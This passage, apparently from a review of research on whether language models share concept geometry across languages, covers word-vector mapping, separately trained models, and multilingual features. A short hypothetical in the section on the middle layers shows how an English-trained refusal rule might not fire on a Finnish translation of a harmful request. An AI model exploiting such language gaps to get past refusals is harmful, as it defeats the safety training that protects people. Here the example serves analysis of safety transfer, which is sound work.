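Kim and colleagues conclude that the similarity of the languages matters more than the amount of text, which does not explain this ranking. A German system with one million sentences per language scored within about two points of one with 100 million. The Chinese and Kazakh systems had more than one million sentences, with 30.8 million and 18.5 million respectively.

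However, some of the apparent distance between Chinese and English came from the choice of text. Most of the Chinese sentences were from newspaper agencies between 1995 and 2008, and the English ones were from online news. When Kim and colleagues used only 1.7 million Chinese sentences from online news between 2008 and 2018, and English news from 2014 to 2017, the score rose from 1.5 to 5.4 into English and from 2.5 to 15.1 into Chinese. Differences in topic also lowered scores between closer languages. The German-to-English score fell from 23.3 to 11.5 when the English text was news and the German text was about politics.

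One of their examples resembles the mistakes that Patra and colleagues found. A German headline offered *vier Karten* ("four maps") of Munich, and the system translated this as "Eight things". It had learned that *vier* was a number, but it confused *four* with *eight* because the two words occur in such similar contexts.

Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, tested a system that begins by mapping word and phrase vectors using the self-learning method. They trained it on French documents from the United Nations and on English ones that were not translations of them. It scored 27.0, not far below the 29.9 of a system trained on translated sentences. When they replaced the English documents with web pages, the score fell to 3.9. For Russian, the system scored 21.2 with United Nations documents and 0.7 with English web pages, compared with 26.9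 for a system trained on translated sentences. With web text for both languages, it scored 0.2 when translating from Sinhala and 0.4 from Nepali.

The French result with web pages depended on chance. In ten runs of the word-mapping stage, five translated fewer than 0.1% of test words correctly and the other five more than 15%. A complete system built on one of the better runs scored 17.4 instead of 3.9. Repeating only the mapping, on the same vectors, gave nearly the same result, so the variation came from the random start of vector training. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that some starts produce more isomorphic spaces than others. If so, chance differences in shape can determine whether the method works at all when two languages are near the limit of what it can match.

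### Too little text

These failures mostly concern the search for a map. In 2020, Vulić and colleagues ran experiments that bear more directly on whether a good map exists, because they supplied a dictionary of up to 5,000 word pairs throughout. They found that mapping from English is more accurate for languages with larger Wikipedias (correlation .72). Languages unlike English also tend to have small Wikipedias, so an effect of scarce text could easily be mistaken for an effect of linguistic distance.

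To separate the effect of scarce data from that of language distance, researchers trained Spanish word vectors on ever smaller samples of Spanish Wikipedia. Translation accuracy and isomorphism with English both fell as the samples shrank, as they did for Arabic and Japanese. Scarce data alone can cause this drop, as a control experiment within English showed most clearly. The researchers mapped English vectors trained on a sample of Wikipedia onto English vectors trained on all of it. Every frequent word matched itself only when the sample reached a million sentences, and rarer words needed five million. Most low-resource languages have smaller Wikipedias than that.

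They then compared Spanish with neighbouring languages under increasingly equal conditions. They cut the Wikipedias to the same size, chose articles on the same subjects, and finally replaced each inflected word with its dictionary form to remove differences in grammatical endings. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for mapping from English.

| | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | .757 | .466 | .291 |
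| Samples of equal size | .662 | .411 | .251 |
| Same subjects | .663 | .420 | .243 |
| Same subjects, dictionary forms | .533 | .404 | .129 |

The gap shrank by more than half, but only because Spanish got worse. Basque never scored higher than it had with its full Wikipedia. If its endings had been the main obstacle, removing them should have raised its score, but the score fell slightly. Errors by the software that finds dictionary forms may have hidden some benefit. Vulić and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to other differences between the languages.

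The Quechua result is more striking but harder to interpret. With samples of only 409,000 words on the same subjects, Spanish scored .081 and Quechua .060. Spanish became almost as hard to map as Quechua, which shows that mapping any language fails with so little text. But because both scores are close to zero, we can't tell from them whether Quechua would catch up with Spanish if it had more text. Galician, a close relative of Spanish, is a better test. It scored .689 with its full Wikipedia, and on equal samples about the same subjects the two languages scored .671 and .669.

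Vulić and colleagues conclude that most of the failures come from poor word vectors rather than differences between languages. Their evidence supports this for languages with very small Wikipedias. It is less convincing for Thai and Korean in the 2019 study, because both languages had vectors from large web collections and still scored well below Hungarian with the same number of word pairs.

### Training spaces to match

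If separately trained spaces differ because of how researchers train them, better training should make them more alike. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) compared two approaches on the same translated sentences. In the first, they trained each language's vectors separately, then mapped them with the self-learning method, without a dictionary. In the second, called joint training, they trained each word's vector to predict both the word's neighbours and those of its translation in the matching sentence.

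| Into English from | Accuracy, mapped | Accuracy, joint | Eigenvector similarity, mapped | Eigenvector similarity, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 89.0% | 92.4% | 47.8 | 31.2 |
| Italian | 85.9% | 90.0% | 43.9 | 26.5 |
| German | 83.1% | 89.2% | 39.4 | 32.8 |
| Finnish | 56.8% | 85.2% | 115.9 | 28.9 |

In this experiment, the texts in each language pair covered the same topics and the same program trained both spaces, but the separately trained Finnish space still differed from English far more than the others did. The remaining explanations are the language itself or the amount of text, since the Finnish-English collection had 55 million English words and the others had 308 to 503 million. Training Finnish and English together nearly removed the difference.

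Ormazabal and colleagues conclude from this that mapping has limits that joint training does not share. Joint training had an advantage in the comparison, though, because it used the translations and the mapping method ignored them. The joint result is more relevant to premise 3, because it shows that a program that learns two languages together can give translations similar vectors even when separate training would not. It is not direct evidence about premise 2, which is about spaces that models learn from different languages separately.

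*Isomorphic Cross-lingual Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) proposes a way to keep some of this benefit when two languages have few translations between them, by connecting each to a related language with more resources.

Another approach is to reward similarity of shape during training. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, trained Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil vectors to minimise

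L = (1 − β) L_text + β L_shape

where L_text is the usual error at predicting neighbouring words, L_shape measures how far the new space differs in shape from a fixed English one, and β sets the balance. One version of L_shape needs no dictionary. It is 1 minus the relational similarity of the 2,000 most frequent words in each language, with both lists of cosines sorted so that the program never has to know which word translates which.

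When both languages used similar news text, IsoVec helped only a little. With a dictionary, its best version raised accuracy from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali, from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian and from 11.6% to 11.8% for Tamil. It made much more difference when the English vectors came from web pages and a slightly different program:

| Accuracy into English | Bengali | Ukrainian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
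| Ordinary training, no dictionary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IsoVec, no dictionary | 13.5% | 13.1% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary training, with a dictionary | 10.5% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| IsoVec, with a dictionary | 15.5% | 17.3% | 10.9% |

With ordinary training, maps fitted with a dictionary were about 10% accurate, and the self-learning method could not match the spaces at all. Rewarding similarity of shape during training solved most of the search problem and also improved the maps fitted with a dictionary. The gains show that vectors can fit a language's text and still be more like English vectors than ordinary training makes them, but not that the languages' spaces would be alike without the reward.

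The same study found that a higher isomorphism score does not always mean better translation. Across 25 sets of vectors for each language, relational similarity to English should have correlated positively with translation accuracy, but the correlation was −.54 for both Ukrainian and Tamil. Scores that distinguish Spanish from Korean may therefore be too crude to predict which of two similar training methods will give better translations.

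### Tests on low-resource languages

Most of these experiments use languages with plenty of text, or simulate scarcity by using only part of a large collection. In *Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Resource Languages*, Rathnayake, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024) worked on Sinhala, Tamil and Punjabi. They added several later refinements to the self-learning method, such as shorter vectors and rescaling, to find which combination worked best. Other researchers had mostly tested these refinements one at a time.

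Good test dictionaries are also scarce. The most widely used set covers many languages, but its makers generated it automatically, and other researchers have found it to be of poor quality. A hand-compiled set for 100 languages has only ten entries per language pair. Rathnayake and colleagues therefore made new dictionaries for Sinhala and Punjabi and had people check them. Nobody has done this for most low-resource languages, so a low score may partly reflect errors in the test dictionary, and researchers cannot yet say how well a good map would work.

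## Whether models trained on different languages end up with the same geometry

Word vectors give each word a single point, and the maps between them were poor for many distant languages. Language models represent whole sentences. Comparing models that were each trained on only one language is a strict test of premise 2, because none of them can have learned another language's arrangement of meanings from its text. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) reported an early version of this test, with separate models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. A rotation fitted on 10,000 translated sentences matched sentences across the models fairly well, though less well for distant languages. Those models were trained to fill in missing words, while the best recent evidence comes from models that predict the next word, as chatbots do.

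### Similarity on translated sentences

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used Goldfish, a set of small models with a separate one for each of 350 languages. Their main tests covered English, French, Spanish, German, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. These nine models have the same design, with 125 million parameters each, and were trained on comparable amounts of text (about 1,000 megabytes), but they share no training text, vocabulary or parameters.

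The team gave each pair of models the same sentences in their two languages. It represented each sentence by a weighted average of its hidden states, with more weight on later tokens, and compared the two models' representations using CKA, which is 1 when all the relations between items match. As a control, it shuffled one side so that no sentence was paired with its translation. On a standard set of translated sentences, CKA averaged .78 across all 36 language pairs for real translations and .17 for shuffled ones. Three other collections gave similar results. Single words matched less well, at .38 for real translations and .03 for shuffled ones, perhaps because a sentence makes clear which sense of a word the writer means.

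Foreign text in the training data could have produced some of this similarity, so Zhou and colleagues ran a language detector on 5,000 lines from each model's training text. In the eight languages other than English, at most 0.1% of lines were English, or about one megabyte per model, which seems too little to explain the similarity.

The similarity was .82 between English and German but .64 between Chinese and Arabic. The best single predictor was syntactic distance, a measure of how much two languages' grammars differ, with a rank correlation of −.64. Pairs also matched less well if their models were worse at predicting text (−.43). Languages with different grammars also tend to have different ancestors and homelands, so grammar may not be the cause.

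The models became more alike as their training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models can inflate CKA scores, although *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that their correction can itself remove a trend. These points matter little here because the models trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes are the same size and the shuffled scores stayed low throughout. Language still made a difference, since the 1,000-megabyte English model resembled the 100-megabyte English model more than it resembled the 100-megabyte model of any other language.

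Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which different groups developed for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average score was .71 for translations and .18 for shuffled sentences. The check for foreign text did not cover these models, so these results are weaker evidence that a model can learn this geometry from one language alone.

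The team also compared English with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic. At the last layer, translations scored between .39 and .58 higher than shuffled sentences, compared with .62 higher for French and .59 for Chinese. Amharic's advantage at the middle layer was only about .4, because even its shuffled sentences scored .41. These results are encouraging for premise 2, but the models were trained on as much text as the English one, so the comparison tests whether the languages differ too much from English and doesn't show what happens when text is scarce. The training data was also less clean, since about 1.5% of the Swahili lines were English, which would be roughly 15 megabytes.

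### One rotation between two models

A high CKA suggests that a good map between two spaces exists, but it doesn't supply the map. Zhou and colleagues fitted maps between the models for each pair of the nine languages, using about 4,000 translated sentences, and tested them on about 1,000 others. They mapped each test sentence into the other model's space and found the nearest sentence by cosine similarity. They compared a Procrustes rotation with two more flexible maps, an affine map (any linear map plus a shift) and a small neural network. The table gives averages for the last layer. In the harder search, the candidates also included the sentences used for fitting.

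| Map | Right translation found | Harder search | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | .689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 66.3% | .439 |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | .456 |

Without a map, the search almost always failed, as expected for models with no common axes. The rotation found the right translation more often than the other two maps did, even though those maps put sentences closer to their targets.

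Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happened because all three maps minimise squared distance, whereas the search compares directions. In an invented example, the right French sentence is at (1, 1) and a wrong one is at (1, .4). One map puts the English sentence at (2, 2), which is 1.41 from the right sentence but in the same direction. The cosine is 1.00 with the right sentence and .92 with the wrong one, so the search returns the right sentence. Another map puts the English sentence at (1, .5), only .5 from the right sentence, but the cosines are .95 with the right sentence and .997 with the wrong one, so the search returns the wrong sentence.

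Flexible maps tend to make errors of the second kind. Where two languages agree poorly along some direction, a map can reduce its average squared error by shrinking that direction, because a guess near the average produces less error than a wrong guess far from it. But that direction may be what distinguished a sentence from its neighbours. A rotation cannot shrink any direction, so it preserves every angle between the English sentences. Xing and colleagues had found a similar advantage for rotations between word vectors in 2015.

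The rotation was far from exact. At layer 8 of 12, for four pairings with English, the total error was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. About 90% of the squared error lay outside the ten directions along which the target sentences varied most, and was spread over many directions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the spaces are approximately isometric only along their main directions. A rotation could therefore match sentences well but still misplace a concept that depends on a minor direction.

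The middle layers matched best. In the harder search, accuracy reached 98.1% from English to French, 97.7% to Chinese and 92.2% to Arabic. All these maps relied on translated sentences, and the team did not try to find a map without them. It also did not fit maps for the four low-resource languages.

### Moving a fact from one model to another

Two models' concept spaces could look alike even if neither model could use the other's hidden states. Zhou and colleagues tested this with activation patching, replacing a model's hidden states partway through its computation and seeing how its output changes.

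The researchers used 30 countries and their capitals. For example, they give the English model "The capital of France is" and save its hidden states at *France*. They then give the German model the German for "The capital of Japan is" and replace its hidden states at the German word for Japan with the rotated English ones, from some chosen layer up to the last. If the rotation preserves the meaning, the German model should now assign *Paris* a higher probability.

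The team counted a success whenever the probability of the English model's answer rose at all, even if the German model did not choose *Paris*, so a random change would succeed about half the time. Across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated English states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. The natural ceiling was 76% to 98%, measured with replacement states from the target model itself as it processed text about France in its own language. Random states with the same average and spread as the English ones succeeded about 50% of the time, and English states without the rotation succeeded less often than that.

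The team had fitted the rotations on whole sentences for a different purpose and did not adjust them for this test. However, it chose the starting layer separately for each language to get good results. With a fixed starting layer, the German figure fell from 85% to 79.7%. The table gives that result and four others for English and German.

| Fact (number of cases) | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random state |
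|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country (870) | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| Country of a city (870) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| City of a landmark (450) | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Continent of a country (398) | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Author of a work (132) | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |

Random states did much worse than 50% on some facts, so the 53.3% rate for continents is better than it looks. Two other sets, on composers and inventors, had only 56 cases each, too few to be conclusive.

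This is stronger evidence than CKA because it shows that a model can make some use of a concept from a model that never saw its language. But the test used simple facts about famous places and works, and measured only the first token of each answer. The result supports premise 2 but not premise 3, because the English states helped only after a rotation.

### Why separate training could lead to the same space

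*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that separately trained encoders agree up to a rotation under idealised conditions. The theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn from pairs of related inputs, such as two captions of one photograph. Training gives paired inputs similar vectors, and a second requirement stops the encoder from giving every input the same vector.

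The proof imagines a world with a finite number of states. Each medium, such as images or text, shows every state in its own way and never shows two states identically. If h(z) is the vector for state z, training minimises

the average of |h(z) − h(z′)|² over the training pairs,

subject to the conditions that each of the k coordinates has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Balestriero and LeCun further assume that both media pair the same states equally often, and that training has unlimited data and finds the best possible solution.

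Under these assumptions, switching medium only relabels the states. The formula depends on which states form pairs, not on what they look like, so the mathematical problem is the same for both encoders. Rotating all the vectors preserves the distances and the conditions, so every rotation of a solution is also a solution. The best coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records which states form pairs. If there is a gap between the last eigenvalue that the encoder keeps and the first that it drops, those eigenvectors span a unique k-dimensional space. Any two valid sets of axes for that space differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the same is true of any two solutions.

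In the smallest case, the encoder gives each concept a single coordinate. Suppose the world contains only dogs, cats, bread and cheese, all equally common, and the training pairs are always two animals or two foods. The best solution puts both animals at 1 and both foods at −1, or the other way round. An English encoder might learn the first arrangement and a Spanish encoder the second, in which case a reflection, which flips the signs, would make them match exactly.

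Real languages break these assumptions. A Russian sentence with *ruka* can describe two different states in the same words, and texts in two languages connect different things if they cover different subjects. A second theorem covers differences in the pairs. Let p(z) be how common state z is, and π(z, z′) how often z and z′ form a pair. For each language, define a matrix with entries

K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z) p(z′))

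If the states are equally common in both, then after the best rotation

typical distance between the two vectors for a state ≤ (2√2 / δ) ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where the typical distance is a root-mean-square average and δ is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped, for the second matrix. Suppose that the matrices differ by .05 and the encoders use four coordinates, so that a typical vector has length 2. With a gap of .5, the distance can be at most .28. With a gap of .1, the limit is 1.41, which guarantees very little. Small differences in what texts connect are therefore harmless for concepts that stand out clearly, but may matter a great deal for those that barely do.

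The bound gives only a worst case. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of it.

### Finding the rotation without translations

Even if the theorem's conditions held, someone would still have to find the rotation. The simplest statistics of untranslated text, the average vector and the spread in each direction, can't identify it. The training conditions fix the average at zero and make the spread equal in every direction, so every rotation fits these statistics equally well. Balestriero and LeCun show that k translated pairs are enough to determine the rotation, provided that their vectors span all k dimensions.

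Finer structure is sometimes enough to match two spaces without any known pairs, as irregular spacing was for the four words on a circle and as Jha and colleagues found for text encoders. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matched photographs with captions this way. It grouped each set into clusters, then matched clusters that were similarly related to the others in their set. Across 21 combinations of image and language models, an average of 15.4% of the candidates were closer than the true match. Chance would give 50%, and a system trained on 400 million captioned images gave 0.06%. The method recovered broad subjects but not exact matches.

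The method worked better the more similar the two spaces were by CKA. But calculating CKA requires known pairs, and Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough for the method to work. This is a serious limitation for languages with few translations, where a method that doesn't need pairs would be most useful.

### How far the theorem reaches

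Most language models are not JEPAs, and Balestriero and LeCun regard next-word prediction as a poor route to agreement. They show that its loss has a similar form. If h is the vector for the text so far, w_v the vector for a possible next token v, and y the token that actually follows, the loss is

−h · w_y + log Σ exp(h · w_v), summed over all tokens v

The first term pulls the vector for a text towards the vector for its continuation, and the second stops all the vectors from collapsing together. Each training pair is the beginning of a document and its continuation. The two share the author's wording and style as well as the subject, and an encoder that uses dimensions for style has fewer left for features that another medium could match.

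Even in an ideal model, next-word prediction determines the vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which can change the shape of the space, unlike a rotation. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every h and halving that of every w changes the shape but not the predictions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the rotations that Zhou and colleagues found, and the evidence for them is purely experimental.

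Balestriero and LeCun experimented with images, video and text but did not compare two languages. They trained text encoders on descriptions of web images and scored each by how many nearest neighbours it shared with an image model. An encoder that learned from different descriptions of the same image scored .109 after 21.6 million training samples, while one trained on next-word prediction needed 900 million to reach .111. With 900 million samples, the first kind of encoder reached .184, ahead of a language model 660 times its size (.154). But image-captioning software wrote most of these descriptions, and in a smaller test, replacing them with the original web text and a paraphrase cut the score from .107 to .060. The method would also be hard to apply to most languages, because ordinary text is rarely labelled to show which passages describe the same thing.

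Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a theory closer to the case of two languages in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. They invented pairs of languages whose sentences are generated from a tree of rules. The languages in a pair share the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but differ in the lower levels, which stand for words and local grammar. They trained a separate next-word predictor on each language. Translations had similar neighbours in the two models, especially in the middle layers, and the match was better when the languages shared more levels.

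In further experiments with a single model trained on both languages, the similarity was weak when there was little text. Doshi and colleagues explain that a model learns the rules from the bottom up, so with too little text it never reaches the levels that the languages share. This fits Zhou and colleagues' findings on grammar, training data and middle layers. But Doshi and colleagues designed the invented languages to divide up meaning identically, so the experiments show how premise 2 could follow from premise 1 but do not test premise 1. Similar geometry also did not produce shared coordinates by itself. Even inside one model, a detector trained on one language worked in the other only if enough of the training sentences mixed the two.

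## Whether a multilingual model keeps one set of concepts for all its languages

Two separately trained models can share a geometry, but neither can use the other's hidden states without a rotation. A multilingual chatbot is a single model, so its languages could share coordinates as well as geometry. Premise 3 of the argument for transfer is that they do. If so, a rule learned in English could work unchanged in Finnish.

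### Three pictures of the middle layers

There are three common pictures of how a multilingual model represents meaning. In a neutral shared space, the middle layers represent the meaning of a text in the same way whatever its language, and keep track of the language separately. In a space centred on English, all languages again meet in the middle layers, but close to where English is. With separate spaces, each language mostly has its own representations, which overlap only for some concepts or some pairs of languages. The pictures predict different results:

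| | Neutral shared space | Space centred on English | Separate spaces with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words closest to the middle layers' hidden states | No language favoured | English | The language in use |
| Averaging a concept's hidden states across languages | Keeps the concept | Keeps the concept | Blurs the concept |
| Training without any English | Sharing remains | Sharing weakens or finds another centre | Little changes |

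Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, give a formula for the neutral picture. The hidden state h of a word is the sum

h = c + l,

where c depends only on the concept, l depends only on the language, and the two parts lie in subspaces at right angles to each other.

Even with this arrangement, an English rule might not transfer. Suppose a model refuses whenever w · h is above .7. A harmful English request scores .9, with .6 from its meaning and .3 from being in English. If the Finnish part of a hidden state adds nothing, the Finnish translation scores .6 and the model answers it. English training examples would not correct this, because every English request, harmful or harmless, gets the same extra .3. The rule works equally well in both languages only if the language part adds nothing to w · h in either one.

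### Decoding the middle layers early

A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2, a family of open models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

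In one task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives *fleur* ("flower") for the model to translate. On prompts like this, in the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all tokens up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, it favoured the English word, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. It favoured the Chinese word only in the last ten layers.

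Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts rather than English words, and that these concepts are closest to English words because the model saw so much English. They argue against the view that the model translates everything into English first. Until about layer 70, most of the hidden state pointed in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next word, and the lens cannot show what those directions represent.

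The way text splits into tokens also matters. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English was more pronounced for Russian. The logit lens results therefore suggest some pull towards English, but they can't show whether the model uses the same representation for different languages, because testing that requires changing the hidden states.

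### Moving a concept between prompts

Dumas and colleagues did this with activation patching, the method that Zhou and colleagues used between separate models, but they moved hidden states between two runs of the same model. They used the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a translation of *book* from German into Italian, and another asked for a translation of *lemon* from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

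| Layer replaced | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | *lemon* in Chinese |
| 12–16 | *lemon* in Italian |
| 17–31 | *book* in Italian |

Replacing layers 12 to 16 changed the language of the answer but not the concept, so the model must compute the two at different stages. The model could still have one representation of *book* for all languages or a separate one for each.

To find out, the researchers averaged the hidden states for *book* from prompts in five languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than when it received a state from a single language. This is evidence against the five states being rotated copies of one another, because their average would then have been a poor match for all of them. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of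 languages did not help, so the gain came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging cancels errors that occur in only one language, as a majority vote would.

Averaging across languages also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was built specifically to be multilingual. In another test, models wrote slightly better definitions of a concept from its averaged state than from its state in one language.

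This is the most direct evidence for premise 3. Zhou and colleagues' separately trained models could use each other's states only after a rotation, but in this experiment the states worked unchanged. However, Dumas and colleagues tested simple concepts and no culturally specific ones, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also used mostly languages with plenty of text.

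### Translation without a separate route for each pair

If languages share concepts, a model should be able to translate by understanding one language and writing another, with no special machinery for each pair. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They predicted the quality of translation from a source language S into a target language T with

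quality = β₀ + β_S a_S + β_T a_T,

where a_S and a_T are the model's scores on a general-knowledge test in each language. Across 18 languages, this explained 74% of the variation in quality for Llama and 51% for Aya. Adding a term for the product a_S a_T raised the Llama figure by only 0.2 percentage points and left the Aya figure unchanged.

A product of two test scores would not capture everything specific to a pair of languages, such as how closely Spanish and Portuguese are related. In a further analysis, the researchers gave each language one number as a source and another as a target. These numbers explained 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya, which left little that could depend on the particular pair. The researchers also found that the attention heads that mattered most for translation strongly affected whether the model wrote grammatically in a single language.

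These results are evidence against entirely separate spaces. They are consistent with either a neutral space or one centred on English, because a model that translated everything through English would also need only two skills per translation, one for each language.

### Features that languages share

A model's hidden state mixes many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder breaks it down into a small number of active features from a dictionary of many thousands. A feature might stand for a plural noun or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can check whether a sentence and its translation activate the same features.

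*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent grammatical concepts with features shared across many languages, including very different ones. It also found that changing these features has predictable effects, both when a model writes in one language and when it translates.

In 2025, Anthropic traced the features its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used when asked for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features for the concepts of smallness and opposites in all three languages, and other features to produce the answer in the right language.

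Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, applied Anthropic's method to models whose training text they controlled. They trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature f they computed

H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l, summed over the five languages,

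where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. They rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores .43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the proportion of English in the training text. The same pattern appeared in a model trained only on the other four languages, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6, so a shared space doesn't need English. But as the proportion of English rose, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages grew from 77% to 84%.

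H(f) measures only how evenly a feature is active, so a feature for punctuation could score highly without representing any shared meaning. The researchers therefore also traced individual sentences, and again found clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers. In the last layers, a few very active features identified the language. When the researchers switched off the features for one language and added those for another, the word in the new language became much more likely, although getting exactly the right word usually took further changes.

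The model was better in some languages than others, despite its shared layers. Arabic words often split into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble before the model could represent the words' meaning.

### Features that languages do not share

Other studies found less sharing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.2 1B for features that belong to just one of 15 languages. They found 540 among about two million, mostly in the middle and late layers, whereas features common to at least nine languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had relatively little effect on the others.

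The count of 540 features is a poor measure of how many concepts are specific to one language. A feature was counted only if it was active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples. A feature for a rare concept, such as a local form of honour, would never be active often enough to count. Most of the 540 probably track a language's grammar and common words.

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) compared five models on school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, then counted how many of the 128 active features were the same when the model solved the same problem in two of those languages.

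| Model | Active features in common | Problems solved in all six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 137 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers | 151 and 202 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 60 |

Taken at face value, the results show that Gemma has a shared space and Llama has almost separate ones, even though the models are of similar size. But the Llama result is hard to reconcile with the multilingual middle layers that Harrasse and colleagues found in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Part of the difference may come from the method. Phi and Llama solved the fewest problems, so their autoencoders had the least training data. The researchers also matched tokens by counting back from the end of each solution, so they may have compared different steps of the reasoning.

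Their other finding depends less on these details. They trained a second set of autoencoders to activate similar features for the same problem in different languages, which raised the CKA similarity between languages at nearly every layer. They then swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Swaps changed the probabilities less with the new autoencoders than with the original ones at all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but at none of the 16 tested in Gemma. A higher similarity score therefore does not show that a model can use one language's representations in place of another's.

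Some of the difference between languages is a difference between scripts. Serbian is a good test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and converting between them doesn't change the meaning. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features that 30 sentences and their paraphrases activated in five Gemma 3 models. The score is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

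| Pair of sentences | Score |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | .58 |
| Original and paraphrase, same script | .54 |
| Original and paraphrase, different scripts | .47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | .28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | .19 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did, even though the two scripts have no tokens in common. A score of .58 means that only about 73% of the features were the same, if both versions activate equally many. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for the same sentence in the two scripts rose from .50 to .65, while the score for unrelated Serbian sentences fell from about .42 to .21. Serbian is an easy case because both scripts are common in everyday text.

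### How a second language shifts English concepts

If a shared space is a compromise between the languages a model learns, adding a language would change how the model represents English. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 small models of the same design. Some learned only English, and the others learned English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

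The team aligned each pair of models with a Procrustes rotation fitted on 3,000 common English words. It then located 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white to red or sacred to secular. For instance, *wedding dress* might lie nearer to *white* in one model and nearer to *red* in another. English-only models trained from different random starts also differ slightly by chance, so the team subtracted the average difference between them.

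The remaining difference was above zero in all 32 comparisons. When both models had seen the same amount of English, its median was .16 if they had trained on the same English documents and .18 if they had not. On average, the difference was largest in the middle layers. It was present at the first check, after 500 training steps, and at the end, after 3,000. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the added language.

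The size of the effect is harder to judge, because these numbers have no natural scale. On the team's measure, each concept's 25 nearest neighbours changed by only .015 more than chance variation. The models were small, each language had one training run per condition, and the team did not test whether the models' output changed.

The finding complicates the view that a model's shared concept space is neutral between languages, but it isn't evidence that each language has a separate space. If English and Chinese had nothing in common inside a model, learning Chinese should not move English concepts at all. Together with Harrasse and colleagues' results, the finding suggests that languages share concepts in the middle layers, and that the position of those concepts depends on the mix of languages in the training text. English is near the centre of many models' concept spaces because most of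 their training text is in English.

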